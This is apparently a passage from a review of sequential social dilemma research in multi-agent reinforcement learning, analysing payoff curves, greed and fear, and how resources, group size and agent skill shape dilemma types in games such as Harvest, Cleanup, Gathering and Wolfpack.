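Even Claude's teams moved in the same direction in OpenHarvest. Their agents averaged 13.5 points, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models' teams. But from the third trial on, nearly all of these agents noted that restraint wasn't worthwhile because others would strip the patches anyway, and their orchards began to die sooner.

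### People playing Cleanup

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play Cleanup. The groups succeeded when players could identify each other and track how much each had cleaned, and failed when players were anonymous.

To check that the game is a social dilemma, the researchers compared the returns of a policy that cleans and eats with those of a policy that only eats. The 2018 study used a similar pair, in which the defectors couldn't clean. Letting the cooperator eat matters for the left end of the curves because an agent that only cleaned would earn zero however well the apples grew, while one that also eats can profit from its own work. A skilled player could clean the river alone in this version, though it would take a long time.

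Anonymity changes what the players see but not how apples and waste grow. Two fixed policies that ignore the other players' identities would therefore produce identical payoff curves in both conditions. But people behaved very differently. The measured dilemma can't explain that difference, which came from whether players could respond to one another's reputations.

Learning agents reproduced the pattern once the researchers added a reward term that penalized them for contributing less than their peers and, to a lesser degree, for contributing much more. These agents also cooperated when they could identify each other and failed to cooperate when they couldn't.

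People and agents in this study took turns doing the work, whereas other trained agents have tended to specialise. In the 2018 study, groups of five agents averse to earning more than others settled on two regular cleaners. In a recording by Willis and colleagues, one reward-sharing agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. In Kong and colleagues' study, one agent cleaned for everyone and got its reward from gifts by the other three.

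Payoff curves average over cooperators, so they hide differences in what each one earns. Suppose three cooperators earn 0, 30 and 30 because one of them does all the cleaning. The curve shows an average of 20, the same as if they took turns and earned 20 each, even though the agent doing all the cleaning has an obvious reason to stop.

### Externality Mushrooms, a dilemma that failed the test

Externality Mushrooms, the five-player version of Mushrooms that Willis and colleagues tested, seems designed to set private against common interest. It has four kinds of mushroom:

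| Mushroom | Effect of eating it |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 point for the eater |
| Green | 2 points shared by all five players, 0.4 each |
| Blue | 3 points shared by the four other players, 0.75 each |
| Orange | Destroys red mushrooms |

A selfish agent would seem to do best with red, which gives it 1 point immediately instead of 0.4, but the group gets more from green or blue. Willis and colleagues therefore expected a public goods problem like Cleanup, in which agents contribute too little.

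Before the researchers measured any curves, they had a first sign that selfishness might not be holding the group back in Externality Mushrooms. When agents shared more of their rewards, the group's total return fell slightly, whereas it rose in Harvest and Cleanup. Sharing gives agents a stake in each other's success, so it should have raised the return if selfishness had been the problem.

The curves confirmed this. The group's total payoff was highest with one defector, and agents generally did better by cooperating, so their interests mostly did not conflict with the group's.

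This happens because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An additional green mushroom is worth 0.4 to every player, whoever eats it. An additional red one is worth 1 to the player who eats it, or 0.2 per player on average if all five are equally likely to reach it first. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one therefore gives up 0.6 now, but makes more green mushrooms grow. Each of these is worth twice as much to the agent, on average, as a red one, provided that someone eats it.

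Both sets of policies were selfish, but only the cooperators had discovered this, because they had trained with a curriculum that added players in stages. Group size changes the immediate choice, because each player's share of a green mushroom is 2/n:

| Players, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for eating green | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Immediate reward for eating red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

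An agent that starts alone learns to eat green mushrooms because they give twice the immediate reward of red ones. By the time red gives more immediate reward, the agent already eats green habitually and can experience the later benefits. An agent that starts among five learns only that red gives more immediate reward. The reward for eating green arrives many steps later, when another agent eats a mushroom that grew as a result, and the learning algorithm fails to connect it to the earlier choice. Groups trained this way ate almost nothing but red and earned little reward, although each member would have gained by switching to green.

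A group like that is easy to mistake for one in a social dilemma, because all its members act on their own rewards and all end up badly off. Only the matches against cooperators showed that defecting was a mistake that lowered the defectors' own rewards.

Whether a game counts as a social dilemma also depends on the definition. Willis and colleagues require the total payoff to rise with each additional cooperator, but Hughes and colleagues do not. A game whose total payoff peaks with one defector could therefore meet Hughes and colleagues' conditions if an agent gains by defecting when all the others cooperate. Under either definition, the fact that agents generally do better by cooperating counts against a dilemma.

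Guo and colleagues found fear over 30 episodes of Mushrooms, the *SocialJax* version of the game. An agent did better by cooperating only if its co-players cooperated too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from which agents they label cooperators. The *SocialJax* cooperators trained on a common reward and ate far more blue mushrooms than selfish agents, about 20 compared with 4. Blue mushrooms give the eater nothing and, in this version, freeze it for 20 steps, so a lone cooperator feeds four defectors and gets little back. Cooperators in the other study differed from defectors mainly by eating green mushrooms, which reward the eater as well.

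### Coins, snowdrifts, stags and boats

The 2024 study by Kong and colleagues covers all three dilemma types with four small environments: Cleanup, Coingame, a snowdrift game and a stag hunt. The rules of the last three are simple enough to predict the rough shape of their curves.

In Coingame, two players collect coins in their own colour or the other player's. Any coin gives 1 point, but taking the other player's colour costs that player 2. Suppose that the two colours are equally common, that players who want the same coin are equally likely to get it, and that the number of coins collected stays the same. The payoffs per coin are then

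- R = 0.5, because each player takes only its own colour;
- T = 0.75, because the defector gets all its own coins and half of the other's;
- S = −0.25, because the cooperator gets half its own coins and loses 2 points for each of the rest;
- P = 0, because what each player gains by taking coins it loses to the other.

Greed and fear are both 0.25, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the measured curves also showed both.

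Guo and colleagues used the same coin values in *SocialJax* but found only fear, not greed. This is hard to explain by the rules, because a player facing someone who never takes the wrong colour loses nothing by taking every coin within reach. A competent defector should therefore earn at least as much as a cooperator. Unless the cooperators changed their behaviour in response, the lack of greed suggests that the defectors collected coins inefficiently or that the results from the 30 episodes were noisy.

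In the snowdrift game, four players share a map with six snowdrifts. Clearing one gives every player 6 points and costs the player who does it 4. If the cooperators split the work evenly and have time to clear all six, the rules give these returns:

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| C(x) | 12 | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The snow-clearing game is a form of chicken, and Kong and colleagues measured greed but no fear in it. The total payoff is 120 whether one player clears the snow or all four do, because additional cooperators only share the same work. Under these assumptions, the game would fail the test by Willis and colleagues, which requires the total to rise with each additional cooperator.

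The dilemma type doesn't capture how hard it is to learn that cooperation is worthwhile. Cleanup and the snowdrift game have the same measured type in this study, but in larger versions with eight players, ordinary selfish learners earned a total reward of about 135 in the snowdrift game and 0.1 in Cleanup. Clearing a drift brings the agent a net 2 points immediately, while cleaning a river brings a reward only later, when apples grow, and another agent may eat them.

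In the stag hunt, a hare gives 1 point to the player that catches it. A stag needs at least two hunters, who share 10 points, so a pair gets 5 each. Each player leaves the game after one catch. A player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing when it could have had a hare. The curves showed only fear, as intended.

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes another stag hunt, in which six players pair up to row across a river for apples. If both players in a boat paddle, it moves one cell every three steps. If either flails instead, the boat has a 10 percent chance of moving at each step, and a partner who is paddling loses half a point. Each player therefore does best by rowing the same way as their partner.

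The researchers plotted payoff curves for policies that always paddle and policies that always flail, over eight races. The expected shape of the curves follows from their simpler table version of a race, in which a player gets 3 for paddling with a paddler, 0 for paddling with a flailer, and 1 for flailing with anyone. If partners meet at random, a paddler with x paddling co-players out of five earns 3x/5 on average, or 1.8 when x is three, while a flailer always earns 1. Flailing is therefore better when at most one other player paddles, and paddling is better when two or more do.

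*SocialJax* includes three further environments. In Coop Mining, six agents can mine iron alone for 1 point or gold together for 8 points each. Guo and colleagues found that the incentive to defect was mainly greed, because cooperators tend to ignore the iron and leave it all to a defector. In Gift Refinement, a token triples each time an agent gives it away, up to two times. The curves showed fear without greed.

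The third environment, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, has a prisoner's dilemma written into its rules. Agents collect tokens that represent cooperating or defecting, then meet to play a game with payoffs R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1. These payoffs make greed and fear both 2, but the measured curves showed mainly greed. The curves cover whole episodes, in which agents also have to find tokens and partners, rather than the single encounter in the payoff table. The policies therefore need to be measured even when the environment's payoff table is known.

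The table below gives the types by the signs of the two gaps at the ends of the curves.

| Environment and study | Cooperators / defectors | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, Hughes and colleagues | Barred from sparse apples / unrestricted | Not stated | Not stated | Dilemma, type not named |
| Harvest, Willis and colleagues | Trained on shared / own rewards | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
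| Harvest, three maps, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| OpenHarvest, Guo and colleagues | Prompted to care about the group / themselves | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues | Able / unable to clean | Yes | Ruled out by the labels | Chicken |
| Cleanup, Willis and colleagues | Trained on shared / own rewards | Not stated | Not stated, but likely | Dilemma, type not named |
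| Cleanup, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | Yes | No, tied at zero | Chicken by signs only |
| OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues | Prompted to care about the group / themselves | Yes | No | Chicken |
| Cleanup, Kong and colleagues | Clean / only gather apples | Yes | No | Chicken |
| Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues | Trained in growing / full groups | Cooperating generally pays | Cooperating generally pays | Not a dilemma |
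| Mushrooms, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Coingame, Kong and colleagues | Take own colour / every coin | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Coins, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Snowdrift game, Kong and colleagues | Clear snow / wait | Yes | No | Chicken |
| Stag hunt, Kong and colleagues | Hunt stags / hares | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
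| Boat race, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Always paddle / always flail | No, by the rules | Yes, by the rules | Stag hunt |
| Coop Mining, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | Yes | Little or none | Mainly chicken |
| Gift Refinement, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, Guo and colleagues | Trained on common / own rewards | Yes | Little or none | Mainly chicken |

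## How resources and group size affect the dilemma

Most of these environments have adjustable settings, such as how fast apples grow back or how many agents share them. Changing a setting alters what cooperators and defectors earn, so it can change the dilemma type. It also changes what agents learn to do. Many studies report only this change in behaviour, which is easier to observe, but behaviour and dilemma type don't always change together.

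### Scarcity and removal time in Gathering

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. They trained agents at each combination and recorded how often the trained agents fired. The agents fired most when apples were scarce and removals were long. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

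According to the paper's main text, agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and milder when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These descriptions contradict each other when apples are scarce and removals are short. The plot's caption avoids the contradiction by attributing aggression to the combination of scarcity and long removals.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports the same effect of scarcity and then compares Gathering to the prisoner's dilemma. The firing rates don't show that scarcity turns Gathering into a prisoner's dilemma, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

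The payoff matrices could show which settings produced each type of dilemma, since there is one matrix for every combination of settings. However, the published plot gives only the greed, fear and type of each matrix and doesn't label the settings, so readers can't tell from it whether the dilemmas of other types came from plentiful apples, short removals or something else.

According to Leibo and colleagues, agents stay peaceful when apples are very plentiful because the apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them. An agent therefore gains nothing by removing its rival.

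The invented Gathering example from the section on two-player matrices can show how this affects the type. In that example, an attacker keeps a peaceful player out for 60 percent of the episode, two attackers keep each other out for 30 percent each, and attacking costs 5 apples. Now suppose that an agent can eat at most 100 apples per episode, and that the number of apples available varies:

| Apples | R | S | T | P | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Type |
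|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 75 | 45 | 25 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 75 | 30 | 85 | 55 | 10 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 95 | 65 | −5 | 25 | Stag hunt |

Some greed remains even when there are more apples than one agent can eat. With 150 apples, two peaceful agents get 75 each, so an agent that removes its rival can eat faster. Greed disappears once there are enough apples for both. With 200, both agents already eat as fast as they can, so an attack only wastes time.

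With 200 apples, fear remains because the defectors in the matrix are fixed policies that keep shooting even when they gain nothing by it. A peaceful player facing one of them loses 60 percent of the episode, while a player that shoots back loses only 30 percent, so the measured type is a stag hunt. Selfish agents trained in this world would have little reason to start shooting, so they could remain peaceful even though the environment still counts as a dilemma.

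Greed is also smaller with 50 apples than with 100, because there is less to take. Yet Leibo and colleagues' agents fired more as apples became scarcer. This may be because an agent gives up little food by attacking when apples are scarce, whereas in the example an attacker loses 5 apples regardless of the supply.

Removal time affects the dilemma by changing the share of the episode that an attacker spends alone. Let f be this share when the rival is peaceful, and suppose that two attackers each keep the other out for half as long. With 100 apples, greed and fear are then both 50f − 5, so the game is a dilemma only if f exceeds 10 percent. Leibo and colleagues call removal time the cost of conflict. It hurts the tagged player, but it also makes tagging worthwhile for the attacker.

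Some theoretical models assume the opposite relation between abundance and the temptation to defect. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), agents choose between low and high consumption, and high consumption becomes more attractive as the resource becomes more available. The relation differs because defecting here means taking more, which is worthwhile when there is more to take. Removing a rival is worthwhile when the rival's meals come at one's own expense.

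In these models, the agents' choices also change the resource, which in turn changes the payoffs. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) sets separate values for greed and fear under abundance and under scarcity, and mixes the payoffs in proportion to how abundant the resource is. If abundance n runs from 0 to 1, then

greed at n = n × (greed under abundance) + (1 − n) × (greed under scarcity)

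and the same holds for fear. The authors of both papers chose their payoffs and did not measure them from trained policies. Still, the formula points to a limit of the empirical matrix, which averages over a whole episode. In a game like Harvest, where the orchard may start full and end bare, the incentives could differ between the start and the end.

### Capture radius and joint reward in Wolfpack

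In Wolfpack, both wolves get a reward if they are within the capture radius when one of them catches the prey. Leibo and colleagues varied this radius and the ratio of the joint reward to the reward for a lone capture. After training, the average number of wolves present at a capture was higher when either the radius or the ratio was larger. This is again learned behaviour, though a wider radius would also raise the count even if the wolves behaved the same way.

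The payoff matrices included all three dilemma types, but here too the plot doesn't show which settings produced which type. An invented example shows how the two settings could affect the type. Suppose two cooperators wait for each other and make 10 joint captures in an episode. Two lone hunters don't wait and make 16 captures between them. A lone hunter paired with a cooperator makes 12 captures, and the cooperator makes none.

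A lone capture is worth 1. With a narrow radius, the other wolf happens to be close enough to share 10 percent of the captures if it is a lone hunter and 20 percent if it is a cooperator. With a wide radius, either kind shares 90 percent. The payoffs are then:

| Joint reward per wolf | Radius | R | S | T | P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Narrow | 12 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
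| 5 | Narrow | 50 | 12 | 21.6 | 15.2 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | Wide | 50 | 54 | 55.2 | 72.8 | Not a dilemma |

A larger joint reward removes greed, because two cooperators share every capture while a lone hunter shares few of its captures. A wider capture radius removes the benefit of waiting for a partner. Lone hunters share nearly all their captures anyway and make more of them, so mutual defection yields more reward than mutual cooperation.

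When the radius widens in the example, the average number of wolves at a capture rises from 1.1 to 1.9 for two lone hunters, although neither wolf behaves differently. By Leibo and colleagues' measure, the wolves would seem to cooperate more in the setting where cooperation no longer benefits them.

### One stag or two

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports payoff curves measured at two resource levels and states which level each curve belongs to. Four hunters share a grid with four hares and either one or two stags. As in Kong and colleagues' stag hunt, a hare is worth 1, a stag is worth 10 split among the two or more hunters who catch it, and hunters leave the game after a catch. Cooperators always head for the nearest stag and defectors for the nearest hare. These rules are written by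 hand, so the payoffs don't depend on how well an agent has learned.

Both versions are stag hunts, because a lone cooperator gets nothing, but hunting a stag is better than hunting a hare if at least one other player does the same. The number of stags affects how cooperators' payoffs change as more players cooperate. With one stag, the cooperators can earn at most 10 in total, so their average is at most 5 with two cooperators, 3.3 with three and 2.5 with four. Each cooperator beyond the second therefore competes with the others. With two stags, Huang and colleagues found that cooperators earned more as their number increased.

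The second stag can't fully explain that rise. Three cooperators can still catch only one stag, because the two hunters who catch it leave and the third can't hunt alone. The highest possible averages with two stags are therefore 5, 3.3 and 5 for two, three and four cooperators. If the measured average rose at every step, two cooperators must have averaged no more than 3.3 each, so they caught a stag in at most two thirds of their episodes.

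The agents hunting stag may have gone after different stags or run out of time. The two-stag version ends five steps after the first catch, so a defector that quickly reaches a hare leaves the others little time. The one-stag version can run for 30 steps, so the two versions differ in time limit as well as in the number of stags.

The agents' learned behaviour differed more than the dilemma type did. Agents trained selfishly with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, mainly hunted hares when there was one stag but learned to hunt stags together when there were two. Both games were stag hunts, so knowing the dilemma type was not enough to predict this difference.

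### A public good split among more players

Group size can create a dilemma even if nothing else changes. Suppose that n players each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute. The game triples all contributions and splits the result equally among the n players, whether or not they contributed. If x of a player's co-players contribute, the player gets

- C(x) = 3(x + 1)/n by contributing;
- D(x) = 1 + 3x/n by keeping the unit.

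The gain from defecting is D(x) − C(x) = 1 − 3/n. A player gives up 1 by contributing and gets back 3/n:

| Players, n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the contributor | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Gain from defecting | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Payoff if all contribute | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff if nobody contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two players do best by contributing, so there is no dilemma. With three, contributing makes no difference to a player's own payoff. With four or more, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It can't be chicken or a stag hunt at any group size, because the gain from defecting is the same however many others contribute, so greed and fear are equal. Green mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms follow the same pattern for their immediate reward, except that contributing makes no difference at two players instead of three.

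The reward sharing that Willis and colleagues studied gives another way to express the change. If each player keeps a share s of its own payoff, contributing is worthwhile when s is below 3/n. The limit is 75 percent for four players and about 43 percent for seven.

The same threshold appears in models where successful strategies spread through a population. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods* (2011) notes that contributors die out in a well-mixed population when the multiplier is below the group size. Its main result is that on a grid, where players interact only with those nearby, larger groups can make cooperation survive at a much lower multiplier. This result concerns which behaviour spreads, and a player within a single group still earns more by keeping its unit.

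If the multiplier grows in proportion to n, adding players doesn't change the individual incentive. With a multiplier of n/2, for example, a contributor always gets back 0.5 and would gain 0.5 by defecting. But full contribution pays each player 2 in a group of four and 20 in a group of forty. The dilemma therefore becomes much milder without changing type, as the gain from defecting falls from 0.5 to about 0.03 of the benefit from mutual cooperation.

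### How people behave in larger groups

In experiments with people, researchers set the payoffs, so they know the dilemma type in advance and measure only behaviour. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups contributed less efficiently when each person's return from a contribution fell as the group grew. When the return was held constant, group size alone had no significant effect.

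*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Participants divided tokens between a private account and a group account over ten rounds. The groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than those of 4 and 10, which contradicts the common belief that large groups inevitably do worse. Weimann and Brosig-Koch found that small variations in the individual return still had a strong effect on contributions in large groups.

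Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested two games that participants played only once. In the first, everyone had 10 cents, and each cent contributed paid half a cent to every player, so the multiplier grew with the group, as in the case above. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty. The incentive to keep the money was the same in both, so people apparently responded to how much more the larger group could gain.

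In the second game, a player could pay 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents in total. The two-player and eleven-player versions are both prisoner's dilemmas, with a greed and a fear of 10 cents each. In both, everyone ends up with 30 cents if all cooperate and 10 cents if all defect. The payoff curves therefore have the same endpoints in both versions, yet about 41 percent of people cooperated when there were two players and about 26 percent when there were eleven.

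The two versions differ in the cases between those ends. A cooperator gives 30 cents to a single partner but only 3 cents to each of ten. With eleven players, four cooperators would each get 9 cents from the other three, which doesn't cover the 10 cents each paid. Five would each get 12 cents and come out ahead. The minimum viable coalition is therefore two in the small group and five in the large one. Du and colleagues note that a dilemma with a larger minimum coalition generally takes more coordination to resolve.

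Many real benefits grow with the group at first and then level off. When they do, Barcelo and Capraro's model predicts the most cooperation in medium-sized groups. They cite a field study of households that monitored the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, in which effort per household was highest in medium-sized groups.

### Harvest and Cleanup with up to seven players

Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent, then added players one at a time up to seven, with 9,000 episodes at each group size and five training runs. In Commons Harvest, their version of Harvest, total reward was highest with a single agent. All five runs stayed productive with two to four players, but with five to seven the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and none could regrow. These results show how learned behaviour changed with group size, but not how the payoffs changed, because the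 researchers measured payoff curves only for seven players.

They explain that the collapse happens because, with more players, the agent that picks an apple bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose that picking an apple too early loses the group 4.5 later apples, which all players would have shared equally. With four players, the agent gains one apple and loses about 1.1, so it does better to wait. With five, it loses only 0.9, so it does better to pick.

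That explanation is plausible, but the collapse doesn't show that the dilemma begins with the fifth player. The map stayed the same, so adding players also left fewer apples for each one. The agents in the larger groups had already trained in smaller ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of group size from that of training history.

Agents may also have divided up the map. It has four large apple patches and two small ones, so up to four agents could each keep a large patch to themselves and suffer all the losses from overpicking it. A fifth would have to share a large patch or take a small one. Willis and colleagues don't report whether agents divided the map this way.

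In Cleanup, the researchers multiplied the growth rates of apples and pollution by n/7 to keep the incentives similar at every group size. Without this change, pollution would build up faster than a single agent could clean it. The total reward rose steadily as they added players, partly because apples grew faster. Willis and colleagues point out that the groups may have cleaned less than would have been best.

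The scaling resembles a multiplier that grows with the group, but it can't keep everything constant because the number of cleaners must be a whole number. With seven players, two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. With three, pollution builds up at three sevenths of that rate, which is less than half, so one cleaner should be enough if each agent cleans at the same speed. A lone cooperator could then earn considerably more relative to the defectors. Fear might be present with seven players and absent with three, despite the scaling.

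Payoff curves at each group size would help to settle these questions. There are 33 possible mixes of cooperators and defectors across groups of two to seven players. At the 225 episodes per mix that Willis and colleagues used, covering them all would take 7,425 episodes, about four times as many as the seven-player curves alone. The *OpenSocialJax* study by Guo and colleagues also lacks curves for different group sizes, since it covers only teams of five.

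For Harvest, the curves could separate three explanations of the collapse:

- If cooperating pays more with up to four players and defecting pays more from five on, group size creates the dilemma.
- If defecting already pays more with two players, the small groups stayed productive in spite of a dilemma, perhaps because the agents kept habits they had learned alone.
- If cooperating still pays more with five or six players, those groups collapsed because the agents learned badly, as happened in Externality Mushrooms.

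The researchers would also have to decide whether to use the same cooperator and defector policies for every group size. If they did, any change in the curves would come from the number of players, but a policy that learned restraint among seven agents might leave too many apples unpicked when there are only two. Policies trained separately for each size would be better adapted, but then both the policies and the number of players would change. If greed appeared with the fifth player under both approaches, the cause would probably not be poorly adapted policies or a change of policies.

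## How the learners' capacity, patience and training affect the result

The agents in these games also have settings, such as the size of their neural networks, how steeply they discount future rewards and how long they train. Changing these settings can alter what the agents learn to do and what cooperators and defectors earn, even though the rules of the game stay the same. If those earnings change, the measured dilemma type may change too.

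### Network size, patience and experience in Gathering and Wolfpack

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the agents. They recorded how often the trained agents fired in Gathering as apple scarcity varied, and how often wolves captured the prey alone in Wolfpack as the bonus for joint captures varied.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
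|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Less discounting of future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |

Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the larger network helped them learn the more complex behaviour in each game. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples almost without regard to the other player, but an aggressive one has to find its rival and aim at it. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but two wolves hunting together have to coordinate. In their general summary, Leibo and colleagues add that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity.

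Patience probably encourages defection in Gathering because the benefit of a hit comes only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. An apple picked 50 steps after the shot is worth about 61 percent of an immediate one with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about half a percent with a factor of 0.9. But when apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack.

This explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack, and Leibo and colleagues don't offer another. One might expect the opposite result there, because a wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick reward for a larger one later.

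The agent trains on random samples from its store of experience, which holds past steps of play. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and one million steps, or 100 and 1,000 episodes. They attribute the larger store's effect to the extra experience it gives an agent of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, this helps more with dodging than with aiming, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves learn to hunt together. Unlike longer training, a larger store also keeps older data, so an agent learns partly from what the other player used to do.

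All of these results are measurements of behaviour. Leibo and colleagues estimated a payoff matrix for each setting of the environment, but they reported none for each network size, discount factor or size of store. The experiment therefore shows that agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering, but not whether they earned more from attacking than agents with smaller networks did.

### How skill can change the measured type

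Capacity could still affect the type of game, because the payoffs depend on how well each policy cooperates or defects. A defector that aims badly lowers T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and raises S, the cooperator's payoff. Cooperators that coordinate badly lower R, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The invented examples from earlier sections illustrate this. In the Gathering example with 100 apples, an attacker keeps a peaceful rival out for 60 percent of the episode and misses 5 apples. Suppose a clumsy attacker keeps the rival out for only 20 percent and misses 15. As before, two attackers each keep the other out for half as long as they would a peaceful rival. In the Wolfpack example with a narrow capture radius and a joint reward of 5 per wolf, suppose only the number of joint captures by two cooperators varies.

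| Invented case | R | S | T | P | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, clumsy attackers | 50 | 40 | 45 | 35 | −5 | −5 | No dilemma |
| Gathering, skilled attackers | 50 | 20 | 75 | 45 | 25 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Wolfpack, 3 joint captures | 15 | 12 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 | Not a dilemma, since P > R |
| Wolfpack, 4 joint captures | 20 | 12 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
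| Wolfpack, 10 joint captures | 50 | 12 | 21.6 | 15.2 | −28.4 | 3.2 | Stag hunt |

Each game's rules stay the same, but its classification can depend on how skilled the agents are. In Gathering, attacking is worthwhile only when the attackers are good at it, and in Wolfpack, hunting alone is tempting only while the cooperators are poor at hunting together. A researcher who used small networks could therefore conclude that Gathering is harmless and Wolfpack is a prisoner's dilemma, when with more capable agents Gathering would be a prisoner's dilemma and Wolfpack a stag hunt.

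Similarly, imperfect hunting in the grid stag hunt cut R from 25 to as little as 8.4, although the game type stayed the same. In Externality Mushrooms, the defectors' lack of skill was a failure to learn which choice gave them more reward.

To test the effect of capacity, an experimenter could train cooperators and defectors with each network size in the same environment and estimate a separate payoff matrix for each size. If greed in Gathering rose with network size, the extra firing that Leibo and colleagues observed would be at least partly a response to better payoffs. If greed stayed the same, the smaller networks had probably failed to learn an attack that would have earned them equally high rewards.

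### Twelve agents learning to harvest

Training can change the payoffs too, and the apple-harvesting study by Perolat and colleagues shows this most directly. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 10 percent per step if more than four apples are nearby, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents on a large map went through three phases:

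1. **Naivety, up to about episode 900.** The agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they came across. They soon stopped using the tagging beam, because they found no benefit in it. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. **Tragedy, from about episode 900 to 1,500.** The agents had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map, in one recorded episode by about step 500. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.
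3. **Maturity, from about episode 1,500 on.** The agents discovered that they could tag a rival to keep it from taking scarce apples. They then learned to do so when apples were more plentiful as well. With more agents out of the game at any time, the apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

Each agent was learning to increase its own reward throughout, but in the second phase this learning reduced the group's reward. If the researchers had measured payoffs with agents from the first hundred episodes, unrestrained harvesting would have looked fairly harmless, because the harm appeared only once the agents could harvest quickly.

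Perolat and colleagues also gave the tagging beam to only one of the twelve agents, to see what tagging does for an agent. That agent used it to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples. The other eleven usually used up the apples on the rest of the map, and the tagger collected more than they did.

The order in which agents learn can matter as well. On maps with walled regions, when all twelve agents could tag, the first to learn to defend a region took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally productive, but persisted when apples were denser in one region. Early learners had no such advantage on maps that were harder to defend. Payoff curves would hide an early learner's advantage because they are averages.

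### Payoff curves early and late in training

Perolat and colleagues measured payoff curves for taggers and non-taggers at several points in training. These curves show how the agents' incentives changed while the rules stayed the same.

After 500 episodes, each additional agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. Tagging therefore benefited the group, probably because it left fewer agents harvesting at once. This is a little puzzling, because agents in the main experiment were giving up the tagging beam at this stage. If the agents classed as taggers rarely fired it either, the curves may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

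After 3,000 episodes, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger regardless of how many of the others tagged. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. But the average return was highest when only five tagged, and any non-tagger who then started tagging would have earned more while lowering that average.

A switch from tagging to not tagging also affected the other players differently. With more than five non-taggers, one more raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This makes sense if the switch leaves the taggers with fewer rivals that tag, while the non-taggers have to share the apples they can reach with another player.

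If not tagging counts as cooperation, the later curves show both greed and fear, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires twelve non-taggers to earn more than twelve taggers, and the optimum at seven doesn't establish this. It is also doubtful that not tagging counts as cooperation, because by Peña and Nöldeke's definition a cooperative choice never harms another player, and not tagging harmed everyone early in training and the other non-taggers later. The safest description is that self-interest leads to more tagging than is best for the group, and that some tagging is better than none.

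In an appendix, Perolat and colleagues plotted curves at the end of training for three further comparisons:

| Comparison | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Network size | One hidden layer of 5 units | Two hidden layers of 32 units each |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |

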